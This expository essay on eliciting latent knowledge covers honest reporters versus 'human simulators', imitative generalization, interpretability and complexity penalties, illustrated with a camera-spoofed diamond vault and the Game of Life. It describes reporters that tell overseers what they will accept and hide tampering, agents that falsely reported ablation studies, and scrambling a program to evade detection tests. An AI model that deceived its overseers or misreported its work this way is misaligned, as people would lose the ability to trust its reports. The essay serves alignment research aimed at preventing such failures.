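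Evidence from language models suggests that developers should not assume training will produce an honest reporter by default. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, prompted models with claims labeled true or false, all so obvious that the labels fit both "is true" and "sounds true". They then tested the models on surprising truths and common misconceptions. During pre-training, the models switched back and forth between the two readings, although their scores on ordinary datasets stayed stable. In a similar test, the answers to the example sums happened to count upward, so a model could either add or continue the count. One model with 32 billion parameters solved the next sum 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, never after 2.19 trillion, and 82% of the time after 2.21 trillion. These models picked up a pattern from a prompt, so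 the results do not show what a trained reporter would do, but they do show that a model's choice between two patterns that fit the same examples can change during training with little outward sign.

### From single answers to whole theories

Friedl and colleagues extend their results to Scientist AI in a remark, without a separate proof. The extension is reasonable, because an "agent" in their sense needs only a way of choosing answers and a utility that scores them. It is a separate question whether Scientist AI's training objective satisfies the indifference condition.

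Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 concern questions about the value of a single variable. Friedl and colleagues leave out ontology mismatch and questions about causal structure. A theory of what happens when a glider hits a type A object is mostly about causal structure, so the theorems as stated do not cover it.

Lemma 1 requires only two utilities that agree in training and diverge elsewhere, so the decision D can be a whole text rather than an answer to a question. Let U reward a text that correctly states the mechanisms the predictor represents, and let Ũ reward a text that people accept. In the Game of Life example, suppose the observers obtain a microscope that shows individual cells in a few regions. In those regions they accept only theories that describe the cells correctly, so the two utilities agree. Everywhere else they see only totals and accept their old table of types. A reporter that writes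 whatever the observers would accept, given what they can see, scores perfectly in the microscope regions and returns to the old table elsewhere. If the developers train on the microscope regions and cannot rule out this reporter, Lemma 1 applies.

Friedl and colleagues do not make this extension, and it depends on assumptions they avoid. "Correctly states the mechanisms" must have a definite meaning, which is doubtful when the predictor's concepts have no human equivalents. The lemma also requires exactly the same texts to be optimal for both utilities during training. A panel of readers would more likely accept several theories of the same data, including some that leave out a mechanism. The lemma would then not apply, but training would be no more likely to select the honest reporter. If incomplete texts get the same approval as complete ones, training may produce a reporter that writes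 incomplete theories even in the training cases.

### Grading theories by their predictions

Developers could avoid relying on a panel's opinion by grading each theory on data that played no part in writing it. A standard score for a theory T is

score(T) = Σ log P(xᵢ | T),

where the xᵢ are the held-out observations and P(xᵢ | T) is the probability that the theory gives them. Persuasive writing earns nothing under this rule.

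The score also penalizes vague predictions. When a glider hits a tub on the first lane, the observers' table gives the true total of five cells a probability of at most 53%, the chance that the debris turns Stable. A theory that correctly predicts five cells scores at least 0.9 bits better than the table on every such collision. After 20 collisions, the data favor the theory by more than 300,000 to one, even if no single result contradicts the table.

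Held-out data are most useful when they come from conditions unlike those in the training data. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that discover equations, gives the example of a polynomial fitted to temperature measurements. The polynomial is accurate within the training range, but beyond 35 minutes it predicts temperatures below the room's temperature. A test inside the training range would not have exposed the error.

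*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) applies this principle to theories written by AI agents. Each agent investigates a simulated system, such as two competing populations that depend on hidden resources. It chooses experiments within a budget and writes its theory as a program, and separate software fits the coefficients. The final program must then predict runs from unfamiliar starting conditions, runs under interventions, and runs several times longer than usual. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 48 of the 80 systems. The tests catch theories that merely fit the data. For example, one model's revisions cut the error on its own experiments by 76%, but the revised program diverged on a hidden test that started from larger populations.

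Ji and colleagues compared 230 programs that had passed every test with the programs that had generated the data. The terms differed in 224 cases, and the number of hidden states differed in 25. Many of these differences are probably harmless, since the same relationship can take several mathematical forms, and Ji and colleagues deliberately accept any program that predicts well enough. The 25 cases matter more to someone who wants to know what the system contains, because those programs would give the wrong number of hidden resources.

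Biological models show a similar gap. *SysBio-SR* (2026) scores methods that infer chemical reactions from measurements over time. Among systems where a method explained at least 90% of the variation under new conditions, between 28% and 44%, depending on the method, had a reaction score below 0.5. A score of 1 means that the method found all the true reactions and no others. These are near ties, since a prediction can pass the 90% threshold and still be measurably worse than the true model's.

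Exact ties also occur. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, generated data from a small model of the atmosphere and gave a discovery program a list of candidate terms that left out every term in the true equations. In two of five runs where the system repeated a small cycle, the resulting equations still predicted held-out data with an R² of 1.00. Gallo and colleagues explain such results by measuring how far two equations f and g differ on the states that the system visits:

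D(f, g) = average of |f(x) − g(x)|² over the visited states.

If D is small, the number of observations needed to tell the equations apart grows in proportion to 1/D. If D is zero, no amount of data from those states is enough.

They give the example of a body on a circular orbit, which could be held there by gravity or by a linear spring. Gravity pulls with strength GM/r² and the spring with strength kr. If k = GM/r₀³, the two are equal at radius r₀, and a body that stays at that radius moves in the same way under both, so no amount of measurement there can show which force is acting. Moving the body to twice the radius would show it, because the spring would then pull eight times as hard as gravity.

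Developers can break such a tie if they can devise and run a new experiment. The SmartVault was designed as a case where they cannot. "The diamond is on the pedestal and the camera works" and "a thief took the diamond and is feeding the camera a perfect fake" assign the same probabilities to all future footage, so any score based on that footage must be equal for both. In Friedl and colleagues' diagrams, replacing the panel with data changes the evaluator but adds no arrow from the hidden variable to the utility.

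The choice of data can bring human opinion back in. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes AI-written theories based on knowledge available up to June 2025 and graded against papers from the following six months. Each prediction's score is the share of relevant papers that support it. Theories written for accuracy did well with or without access to the literature, and those written for novelty did much worse. This is a reasonable test of whether a theory agrees with later findings, but those findings are what researchers reported, so a theory could score well by repeating a mistake common to a whole field.

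A human simulator can also adapt to predictive grading by writing the most acceptable theory that agrees with the predictor's forecasts. It could state the correct rules for cells, predict every total correctly, and still call an undisturbed tub a block.

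## Searching for theories that people can use to predict

Neither better labels nor predictive grading rules out the human simulator, because it can adapt to whatever people understand. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered raising people's understanding to the predictor's level. If people knew everything the predictor had learned, a reporter that simulated them would also give the right answers. This part of their work is the most relevant to written theories, because in it they aimed to improve people's own account of how the world works.

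### Science with AI assistants

People improve their picture of the world by reading, arguing, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science" and treat it as a series of changes to the human Bayes net. Ordinary science could not keep up with a system that learns very quickly, so they imagine AI assistants that speed it up. The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy, and proposals such as debate between AI systems try to prevent this by using only tasks that people can split repeatedly until they can judge each part directly. It is unclear whether these proposals work, but Christiano and colleagues assume that they do, and that the assistants describe their results honestly.

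Someone who operates the vault with this help can carry out attacks that no unaided person would think of, and can label the resulting scenes correctly. Suppose the assistants discover that certain harmless-looking conditions corrupt a camera's memory, because of a fact about transistors that nobody knew. A simulator that checks only for the hundred vulnerabilities people could find on their own would miss this attack and mislabel the scene, whereas the direct translator would label it correctly.

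The counterexample is that science may not reach the same knowledge as gradient descent with the same effort. Gradient descent found the predictor's Bayes net because that net fits the data, whereas science changes the human net only in ways that people understand. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They find it very plausible that training a model to explain why a particular protein folds the way it does would take significantly more resources than training a more powerful version of AlphaFold. Biologists might then get their best predictions from large networks and understand little about those networks except that they predict well.

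Cost matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the same system without safeguards. Developers under competitive pressure might skip anything much more expensive. On a fixed budget, science stops at some body of theory K, the best that people and their assistants could reach. The new human simulator reasons as well as it can from K. When it writes a theory, it chooses

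T_sim = argmax_T P(people who know K accept T | D, o(z)).

As far as the people and their assistants can tell, this reporter answers every training question correctly. Its theory might be better than any existing textbook. But it would leave out whatever the predictor had learned beyond K, and it would not report tampering that exploits that extra knowledge.

Christiano and colleagues call the gap in required resources plausible but do not show that it exists. They concede that someone might argue that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. The AI agents that Ji and colleagues tested found programs that predicted many simulated systems. But the experimenters had generated those systems from equations, so a short theory always existed, whereas protein folding may have no explanation that short.

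### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent acquires knowledge more easily than science does, people could use gradient descent to search for theories. Imitative generalization is a proposal to search for the change in human beliefs that would most improve people's predictions. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review from 2022, traces it to Paul Christiano's worry that neural networks start from the wrong prior. A network's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and the easier ones are not always those that people find plausible. Christiano proposed in 2020 to use people's judgments of plausibility instead. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed a simplified version under the name "imitative generalization".

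Suppose developers have n cases whose outcomes they know, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and a set of new cases whose outcomes they don't know. The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various candidate theories are. A model learns to imitate these judgments, which gives a prior P_H(T) for any theory T.
2. People take a theory as given, look at one case at a time, and say how likely each outcome is. Another model learns to imitate these predictions, which gives P_H(y | x, T).
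3. A search looks for the theory T* with the highest score,

   score(T) = log P_H(T) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, T).

4. People use T* to predict a sample of the new cases, and a model learns from their predictions how to handle the rest.

The score has a prior term, which measures how plausible people find the theory, and a fit term, which measures how well they predict with it. If the cases are independent given the theory, the score equals the logarithm of the theory's posterior, up to a constant. T* is therefore the theory people would consider most probable if they could learn from all the data, although nobody has to look at more than one case at a time. In the SmartVault, x would be the early footage and the actions, y the later footage, and T a change to the human Bayes net, such as a new account of transistors. People would use the improved net to operate the vault and label what happened.

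Barnes's example is a program that learns to name dog breeds from photographs. In the labeled photographs every husky stands on snow, but some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. The theory "huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves" fits the labels perfectly, and so does "a husky is any picture with a mostly white lower half". Ordinary training might produce a network that relies on the snow. In imitative generalization, the choice depends on the prior term, because both theories fit equally well. If people find the description of the dog 10,000 times as plausible as the other theory, it scores about 13 bits higher.

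In this search, people's sense of what is plausible affects only the prior term, whereas training on approval scores a theory entirely by whether people accept it. The prior term stays the same size however much data there is, while the fit term grows with every case. Suppose the observers in the Game of Life find the rules about cells a million times less plausible than their table of object types, which puts the rules about 20 bits behind. Whenever people using the rules can work out that a glider will hit a tub on the first lane, the rules gain at least 0.9 bits over the table. About 22 such collisions would close the gap, and with more of them the rules would score higher than the table.

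The procedure also discourages explanations that play no part in the predictions, because a theory's fit score depends only on the predictions people make from it. (Other designs pursue a similar aim by forcing a system's own predictions to pass through written text.) This protection works only if developers train the model of people's predictions solely to imitate what people would predict, not to predict the actual outcomes. Otherwise the model could learn the patterns in the data, and almost any written theory could score well.

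When two theories fit the data equally well, the choice between them still depends on human judgment, which often helps. For example, a theory saying that the laws of cells hold only when a glider is nearby might fit the observations as well as one saying that they always hold, but people would find the exception arbitrary. Human judgment helps less if people find the false theory more natural.

The formula also picks a single theory. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano wanted the result to represent a full posterior, but the concrete descriptions of the method seem to yield only the most probable theory. This matters when several theories are plausible. If one has a probability of 40% and three others, which all predict the opposite result, have 20% each, the leading theory's prediction is probably wrong. Averaging over theories, as the Scientist AI design does, avoids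 this. A theory could also include its own uncertainty, such as a range for an infection rate.

### Judging a very large theory

A theory that captured everything a powerful network had learned might fill a library. People might need only a few relevant passages to predict a particular case, and a debate between AI systems could point those out. It is harder to judge how plausible the theory is, because the prior applies to the whole theory. A theory made of 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, has about a 0.004% chance of being entirely true.

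Real statements depend on one another, and people cannot recover those dependencies by checking a few statements at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives the example of a four-sided die. Any two of the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last statement is instead "the roll is 2 or 3", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true at once. Someone who checked only pairs could not tell the possible theory from the contradictory one. The same problem arises with larger groups of statements, so a dishonest debater could cite many accurate probabilities in support of an impossible theory.

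Dividing a theory into separate topics may not help either. The review describes an example from the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which a model writes a long series of sentences that gradually shifts from describing huskies to saying that ripe tomatoes are red. Each sentence is closely related to many of its neighbors, so there is no natural place to cut the series into independent parts.

Because of these difficulties, the proposal moved toward the study of networks themselves. By about a year after the original post, Christiano thought the theory would have to reflect something like the structure of the network that people would otherwise have trained. In 2022, Irving thought the theory would likely end up being a network's weights. Barnes had compared imitative generalization to "microscope AI", in which people study what a trained network has learned and use that knowledge themselves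 instead of running the network.

In one version that Barnes described, the theory is a network with written labels for its parts. In the husky example, someone could give the label "husky detector" to a part that detects snow, and the label would fit every training photograph. People could still reject the label if they saw that this part gets no input from the parts that detect ears, tails and fur. It is much less clear that they could check a large network this way, or that labels could make all of its knowledge usable. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed the proposal as an addition to AI debate and conceded that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, and that the versions that would do roughly the right thing were completely impractical.

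### When the best theory drops familiar concepts

Christiano and colleagues set these technical difficulties aside and assume the search succeeds. Their counterexample is an ontology mismatch, in which the theory that predicts best does not use the concepts people ask about. They had hoped the search would add something to the human Bayes net, such as a better account of transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the best net contains neither concept. People who adopted it could predict the footage but might not know how to tell whether the diamond was still there.

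The score rewards predictions of observations, so only the prior term protects a familiar concept. Suppose people consider a theory without everyday objects 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less plausible than one that includes them. If dropping the objects improves the fit by a thousandth of a bit per observation, a million observations are enough to cancel the penalty. The same score that lets the rules about cells beat the observers' table also lets an unfamiliar theory displace concepts that people need.

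The words in a theory can also stay the same while their meanings change, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. For example, "diamond" might come to mean whatever makes the camera show a diamond. A theory that used the word this way could predict the footage perfectly, but it would also imply that the diamond was safe after a thief had taken it and faked the feed.

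Mismatches can also arise outside physics. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that makes long-range predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. People could test its forecasts of public opinion, but they would still need a translation to ask whether someone had acted under threat. Christiano and colleagues note that developers might avoid the problem by using gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors and keeping the human picture of everything else, but they set this possibility aside to focus on the worst case.

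A mismatch does less harm if people want a theory mainly for its predictions. Chemists lost little when they gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning was once supposed to release. But most people who ask for a theory also want to connect it to things they already care about, so they need to know how the new concepts relate to the old ones.

Christiano and colleagues reply that people may be able to understand a theory they could not have discovered. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, a computer to run it on, and the program that turns the simulation into a video of our own lives. Working out the rules unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch each step and look for the parts that correspond to familiar things. The right correspondence might "click into place", perhaps after only a few years.

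In the Game of Life, for example, the observers know of an object of size 5 that moves diagonally, one of size 3 that moves back and forth, and one that flickers between sizes 6 and 8. Given the rules for cells, they could find a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally (the glider), a row of three cells that keeps switching between horizontal and vertical (the blinker), and a pattern that alternates between six and eight cells (the beacon). Because so many details match, these patterns are probably the objects they observed.

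This makes the reply fairly convincing when people know many details about a thing and the new theory reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with it, because they want to describe how people would recognize the right correspondence for any Bayes net, and "it would seem obvious" is not a procedure. The matching details are also ones people can observe. If the observers defined a type A object as "anything that shows a steady total of 4", that definition would match all their observations too, but they could not use it to tell which objects were tubs. A naive search for the right correspondence could therefore produce a human simulator again, which Christiano and colleagues say effectively returns them to where they started.

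### Automating science or automating interpretability

One critic, approaching the problem from formal logic, concluded that it reduces to one of two other problems, depending on what people want to know. If they want to know what is really happening in the vault, they need to automate science, because they need a system that can find out and check the facts. If they want to know how the predictor represents the vault, they need to automate the interpretation of its internal workings. The critic recommended working on interpretability, and thought that Christiano and colleagues had drifted toward automating science by trying to improve what the human teachers know.

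That criticism fits the strategies in which operators or AI assistants supply better labels, but it fits imitative generalization less well, since Christiano and colleagues introduced that strategy in case science was too slow. They also agree that the translation still has to be done after a good theory is found, and they describe interpretability and the training of reporters as extremely closely related. So the claim that the problem collapses is partly a restatement of the problem.

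The critic's more troubling argument is that it is easy to find an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal system, has at least one interpretation that makes all of them true. A reporter that reads the predictor's state also needs an interpretation, which links words such as "diamond" to features of that state. If training rewards only answers that people accept, it rewards any interpretation that makes those answers true.

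Such dictionaries are easy to find. Suppose 1,000 training scenes put the predictor into 1,000 different states. For any list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, right or wrong, some function of the state reproduces the list exactly. Finding a dictionary that fits is therefore no evidence that its words have their intended meanings. The training answers also don't determine the answer for a scene that puts the predictor into a new state, because half of all the possible functions that fit the list give "yes" for that state and half give "no".

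Some of these dictionaries generalize smoothly to the wrong answers. In the Game of Life, one could define "block" as "an object that the observers would take for a block". Whether an object fits this definition depends on the totals, which the predictor's state determines. A reporter could look up the answer in the predictor's state, translate it with this dictionary, and call both type A objects blocks. The statement would be true under the reporter's own interpretation, but it would mislead the observers exactly as a human simulator does. Requiring a reporter to translate is therefore not enough unless it also uses the words as people mean them.

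Christiano and colleagues consider only plain, unambiguous questions, which answers part of this argument. One of their examples is whether a chair is the same one someone was sitting on a minute ago. An AI system that thinks in terms of constantly changing physical fields should still say yes if nobody has touched the chair, because being the same chair explains why it looks the same. If someone had secretly swapped the chair for a replacement chosen to look identical, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. A dictionary that defined "the same chair" as "a chair that looks the same" would make "yes" true even after the swap, but it would lose the explanation people meant to ask about.

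So there is often a fact about which interpretation is correct, even if nobody can define "correct interpretation" in general. But developers training the reporter would still accept the wrong answer if they couldn't see the swap, and would reward the dictionary that produced it. For plain questions, then, easily constructed interpretations create the same practical problem as the human simulator, but they don't show that the questions have no answer.

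The restriction helps less when someone wants a theory. The critic gives the example of a vault that protects a lump of jade in 1763, a century before anyone knew that the name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The vault's AI system turns the jadeite into nephrite. If the owner asks whether the jade is still there, "yes" is correct in the owner's terms, although the owner might care about the difference after learning of it. Christiano and colleagues accept such losses because they do not ask the reporter to explain new concepts. But a written theory of the vault that left out the transformation would omit something important. The critic suggests that a reporter could at least warn people when an answer leaves out details beyond their present concepts. A theory reporter could mark such gaps in its text, if it could be trained to recognize them.

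The critic proposed finding the intended meanings by training a reporter to imitate interpretability experts, who would explain what particular parts of the predictor represent. Researchers could also follow each concept from when it first appears in training, instead of deciphering the finished network all at once. The critic acknowledged that the reporter would copy the experts' systematic mistakes. But the experts would at least base their labels on the predictor's workings, which a person watching only the footage cannot do.

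Later work on interpretability gives some reason to think that these labels could have a definite standard. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that "explanatory faithfulness", a measure of how well an explanation fits a model, is well defined. A causal test of fit could rule out many bad dictionaries. If a feature really represents the presence of a diamond, changing it should change the predictor's forecast of what someone would find on opening the vault. An arbitrary function that merely matches the training answers would usually fail that test. Even with a well-defined standard, though, good explanations may be hard to find or too long for people to use.

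AI agents can now carry out much of this research. According to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the bottleneck shifted in 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. The talk presents a framework that checks whether agents followed their plans, whether their experiments can be repeated, and whether the findings generalize. Some agents claimed to have done ablation studies, in which researchers disable part of a network to see what depends on it, but their code showed otherwise. Reviewers could catch that mismatch by comparing the report with the code, but they have no comparable record for checking an interpretation of the network itself.

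Christiano and colleagues expect interpretation to be hardest where a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's state. If a single neuron represents the diamond, researchers can find it and study its connections. If describing the correspondence takes more information than describing the predictor, the structure that researchers hope to find in the predictor can easily come from the reporter instead. Researchers would then need consistency checks and some way to judge which interpretation adds the least structure of its own. Christiano and colleagues point out that such criteria are essentially regularizers.

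## Penalizing complexity

The simplest such regularizer penalizes complexity. It could favor honesty if translating the predictor's state is simpler than modeling human reasoning, as Christiano and colleagues initially suppose. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not apply to it, because a penalty on a reporter's parameters can distinguish two reporters that give identical answers.

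### The text and the program behind it

Let R be the program that turns the predictor's state z into the theory T. Developers first have to decide whether to measure the description length (the number of bits it takes to specify something) of the text T or of the program R. The two lengths are largely unrelated.

In the Game of Life world, the predictor gives almost all its probability to one type A object being a block and the other a tub. The report "Both objects are blocks" is less than half as long as "The first object is a block and the second is a tub", so a penalty on text length would favor the false report. The penalty would have almost no effect on answers to yes-or-no questions, because both answers are equally short.

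A short program can also write a very long text. Listing every cell in the most probable history takes a line or two of code, and the output could be honest but too long to read. Conversely, a program that decides whether to write the four words "The diamond is gone" may need a long specification of what counts as a diamond in the predictor's terms.

Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing the program. They train the reporter to minimize

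loss(R) = answer loss + λ × complexity(R),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their sample code uses λ = 0.1 and measures complexity by the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, though they doubt that this is the most realistic measure. Developers could instead stop training early, or use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Christiano and colleagues leave the choice open because they think one counterexample defeats essentially all of these methods.

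### A dictionary or a model of human reasoning

A human simulator has to contain the variables people reason with, the dependencies between them, and a procedure for drawing conclusions from them. It also has to find the observations in the predictor's state. A direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in that state. It can leave out how rain relates to wet grass, for example, because the predictor's state already reflects that relationship.

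Suppose the human's Bayes net has 100 yes-or-no concepts, each with three parents. Naming one parent out of 100 takes about 7 bits, so naming three takes 21. The parents' values have eight possible combinations, and giving a probability for each at 7 bits takes another 56. The simulator therefore needs 77 bits per concept, or 7,700 bits in total, before counting its inference procedure. Suppose also that the predictor has a million nodes, and that each human concept is true exactly when two particular nodes are equal. Naming a node takes 20 bits, so the translator's dictionary takes 40 bits per concept, or 4,000 bits in total, and the penalty favors the translator in this example.

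This advantage disappears if the concepts are harder to find. If each concept depended on 100 of the predictor's nodes, just naming those nodes would take 2,000 bits each time and 200,000 bits in total. The simulator would still need 7,700 bits, because its length depends on how people think and hardly at all on how the predictor works.

Christiano and colleagues use this to construct a counterexample to the penalty, in which someone asks how many people are in a room. A predictor might represent the room as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and each further layer plausibly makes the translation back to "people" more complicated. At some point the translation takes more bits than a model of human reasoning. They concede that the example isn't particularly realistic and that the layers cannot go on forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. But they add that the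 internals of existing neural networks look complex enough that translating them may already be complicated.

Reporters that write theories have the same problem. The translator has to express mechanisms as well as facts, and the simulator has to model how people judge whole theories. Both programs get longer, but only the translator keeps growing as the predictor becomes larger and stranger.

### Counting bits in the Game of Life

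For the Game of Life, Christiano and colleagues assume that both reporters can easily handle steps such as extracting the totals or checking whether a pattern is present. That leaves the translator's dictionary of cell patterns and the simulator's account of how objects behave. As the patterns get larger, the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the account grows more slowly.

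They give no figures, so the ones here are only an illustration. A pattern with no regularity that fills a box of n cells takes n bits to describe, one for each cell. The observers' account consists of 200 numbers, such as sizes, speeds and rates. Writing a number as large as n takes about log₂ n bits, so the account takes about 200 × log₂ n bits.

| Cells in the pattern | Bits for the dictionary entry | Bits for the human account |
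|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,329 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,993 |
| 2,224 | 2,224 | 2,224 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,658 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,986 |

The penalty favors the translator up to about 2,224 cells and the simulator beyond that, because doubling the size of the pattern doubles the dictionary entry but adds only 200 bits to the human account. A more complicated account, with 400 numbers instead of 200, raises the crossover to about 4,900 cells, but the penalty still favors the simulator for larger patterns.

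The result depends on the pattern being irregular. If a million-cell object consisted of one 100-cell tile repeated 10,000 times, the dictionary could store just the tile and the number of repetitions, and the translator would have a much lower penalty than the simulator. Many familiar things have regularities of this kind, and nobody knows at what point the translator would start to have the higher penalty for a real predictor. The calculation shows that the penalty fails as a worst-case solution, but not that it would fail on current systems.

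A theory reporter could avoid the complexity penalty for the dictionary by writing out the rules for cells and never mentioning gliders or type A objects. Its program would be short and its theory would be true, but without the dictionary the observers couldn't connect that theory to anything they had seen.

### Reporters for a single question

Developers could keep the dictionary short by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. The translator would then need to represent only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of its model of human reasoning. For instance, to judge whether a moving total of 5 is a glider, the simulator would need to model how often debris emits gliders and what else debris does.

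The observers' table has five specific object types and two catch-all types. A general reporter with an entry of n cells for each of the five specific types needs 5n bits, which exceeds the 200 × log₂ n bits of the human account once n passes about 336. A reporter that handles only one type needs n bits, which stays below the human account until n reaches 2,224. Narrowing the question to one type therefore keeps the translator shorter than the human account for objects up to more than six times as large, but the translator is still longer for objects beyond that size.

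Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a general reporter that has to agree with the narrow one. A theory could be divided in a similar way, with one reporter for what happens when a glider hits a tub and another for how debris settles. Someone would still have to check that the parts fit together.

After publishing its report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals, which it reviewed in *ELK prize results*. Some contestants wanted to limit what a reporter could read, for example to a small, fixed set of the predictor's activations for each question. This could work if the predictor always keeps the facts about one place in the same part of its state, as a simulation of cells might. But a predictor could keep a list of sentences in an internal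 language and add each fact as it comes up. The diamond's location might then be the third entry in one scene and the nine-thousandth in another, so no small, fixed set of activations would reliably contain it.

### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

A reporter that simulates a human may not need to build its own model of human reasoning, because a predictor that forecasts a world with people in it already needs a good model of them. The reporter could use that model, and Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. Scientist AI would be exposed to the same problem, because its predictor has to explain many records of what people said.

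Borrowing the predictor's model of the observers makes the simulator much shorter. If locating that model and feeding the totals into it took 50 bits, the simulator would be shorter than a one-entry dictionary for any irregular pattern of more than 50 cells.

Developers might make this borrowing difficult, for example by keeping the two networks apart. Christiano and colleagues considered this case but chose not to focus on it. A reporter that couldn't borrow could still model people on its own, and that could still be simpler than translation. A method that handles a self-contained simulator has to rely on something other than simplicity, so they treat that simulator as the harder and more general case.

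Another approach is to look for a model of people inside the reporter. Contestants suggested testing whether a second network could use the reporter's activations to predict human behavior, or measuring how much the reporter would have to change to predict people well. According to the Alignment Research Center, a simulator could pass these tests if its program were scrambled. Cryptographers widely consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that others can run it but learn nothing else from it. Scrambling would make the simulator longer, but if it began far shorter than the translator, it could remain shorter.

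### Reporters that fit only one predictor

Here, a reporter "works" with a predictor if its answers look plausible to people in light of the predictions. A translator works only with the predictor it was written for. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th node equals its 187th. If those nodes represented something else, its answers would be gibberish. A human simulator needs only the nodes that hold the observations, so it would keep working after almost any other change to the predictor. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors, as well as penalizing complexity.

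The penalty is log₂ N, where N is the number of predictors the reporter works with. This may look arbitrary, but it has a natural meaning. Someone who already has the reporter needs only log₂ N more bits to say which of the N predictors is the real one. The sum

length of the reporter + log₂ N

is therefore the number of bits needed to specify the reporter and the predictor together. A dictionary that says where to find each concept also reveals much about how the predictor works, so its bits do double duty. The penalty rewards a reporter for compressing the predictor in this way.

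For example, the dictionary for the irregular pattern of 10,000 cells is 10,000 bits long, and the human account is 2,658 bits long. Suppose the predictor is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally long candidates, so identifying it takes 10,000 bits. Suppose also that the dictionary determines 9,000 of those bits, and that the simulator determines only the 100 that concern how the predictor represents totals.

| Predictor | Reporter | Bits for the reporter | Bits left to specify the predictor | Sum |
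|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated (10,000 bits) | Translator | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Complicated (10,000 bits) | Simulator | 2,658 | 9,900 | 12,558 |
| Complicated (10,000 bits) | Simulator that memorizes the predictor | 12,558 | 0 | 12,558 |
| Simple (18 bits) | Translator | 10,000 | 0 to 18 | At least 10,000 |
| Simple (18 bits) | Simulator that memorizes the predictor | 2,676 | 0 | 2,676 |

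With the complicated predictor, the translator scores better even though its program is almost four times as long as the ordinary simulator's. Modifying the simulator to work with exactly one predictor wouldn't improve its score. The modified simulator would store a description of that predictor, check a few details before each answer, and output nonsense if they didn't match. This would remove the penalty for fitting other predictors, but storing the missing 9,900 bits would add an equal penalty for length.

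The simple predictor reverses the result. A cell is either alive or dead and has between zero and eight live neighbors, which makes 18 cases. One bit per case records whether the cell will be alive at the next step, so 18 bits specify the rules completely. Memorizing them adds almost no complexity to a simulator. The translator's dictionary is as long as before, but at most 18 of its 10,000 bits can now be reused. More generally, the penalty favors the simulator whenever the dictionary is longer than the human account and the predictor combined.

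A world with simple rules can still be large. The same 18 bits govern every cell in a region of a million cells. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about physics, where a few laws govern a vast number of atoms. A predictor that uses such rules is short enough to memorize but has enough parts to make translation long.

However, a real predictor needs probabilities for how the world starts out as well as laws. These include everything it knows about human psychology, and could make the predictor far too long to memorize without adding much complexity. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work. A simulator already contains an account of how people answer questions, so it compresses the human part of the predictor about as well as a translator does. The translator would have to gain its advantage by compressing the rest of the predictor, which may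 be simple. They say the question is not completely settled.

Nobody can count the compatible predictors directly, so the proposed algorithm estimates how easy it is to find one. It starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to search for the simplest alternative that is still consistent with the reporter. If a much simpler one exists, the reporter provides little information about the real predictor and receives a large penalty. In practice, the simplest alternative might be a predictor that always assigns certainty to nothing interesting happening, which could agree with almost any reporter unless the test also checks conditional probabilities. A reporter could also lower its penalty by making the search too hard to complete.

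Two contestants proposed penalizing reporters that developers could easily alter to fit many predictors. The penalty would catch the memorizing simulator if its check were easy to remove. The Alignment Research Center replied that a scrambled version of the simulator could hide the check, so that removing it would be as hard as learning a simulator from scratch.

The idea still looks better than a plain complexity penalty. Christiano and colleagues see significant promise in it when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they say appears to be typical. The penalty fails to rule out the memorizing simulator only when the predictor is simple compared with the translation.

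### Shortening the dictionary

When the predictor is too simple to help, developers could try to compress the dictionary. People can identify diamonds without listing arrangements of quarks because they know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter could store a few such facts and search for a function of the predictor's state that fits them. Everything else people know about diamonds would then serve as a test of whether the search had found the right function.

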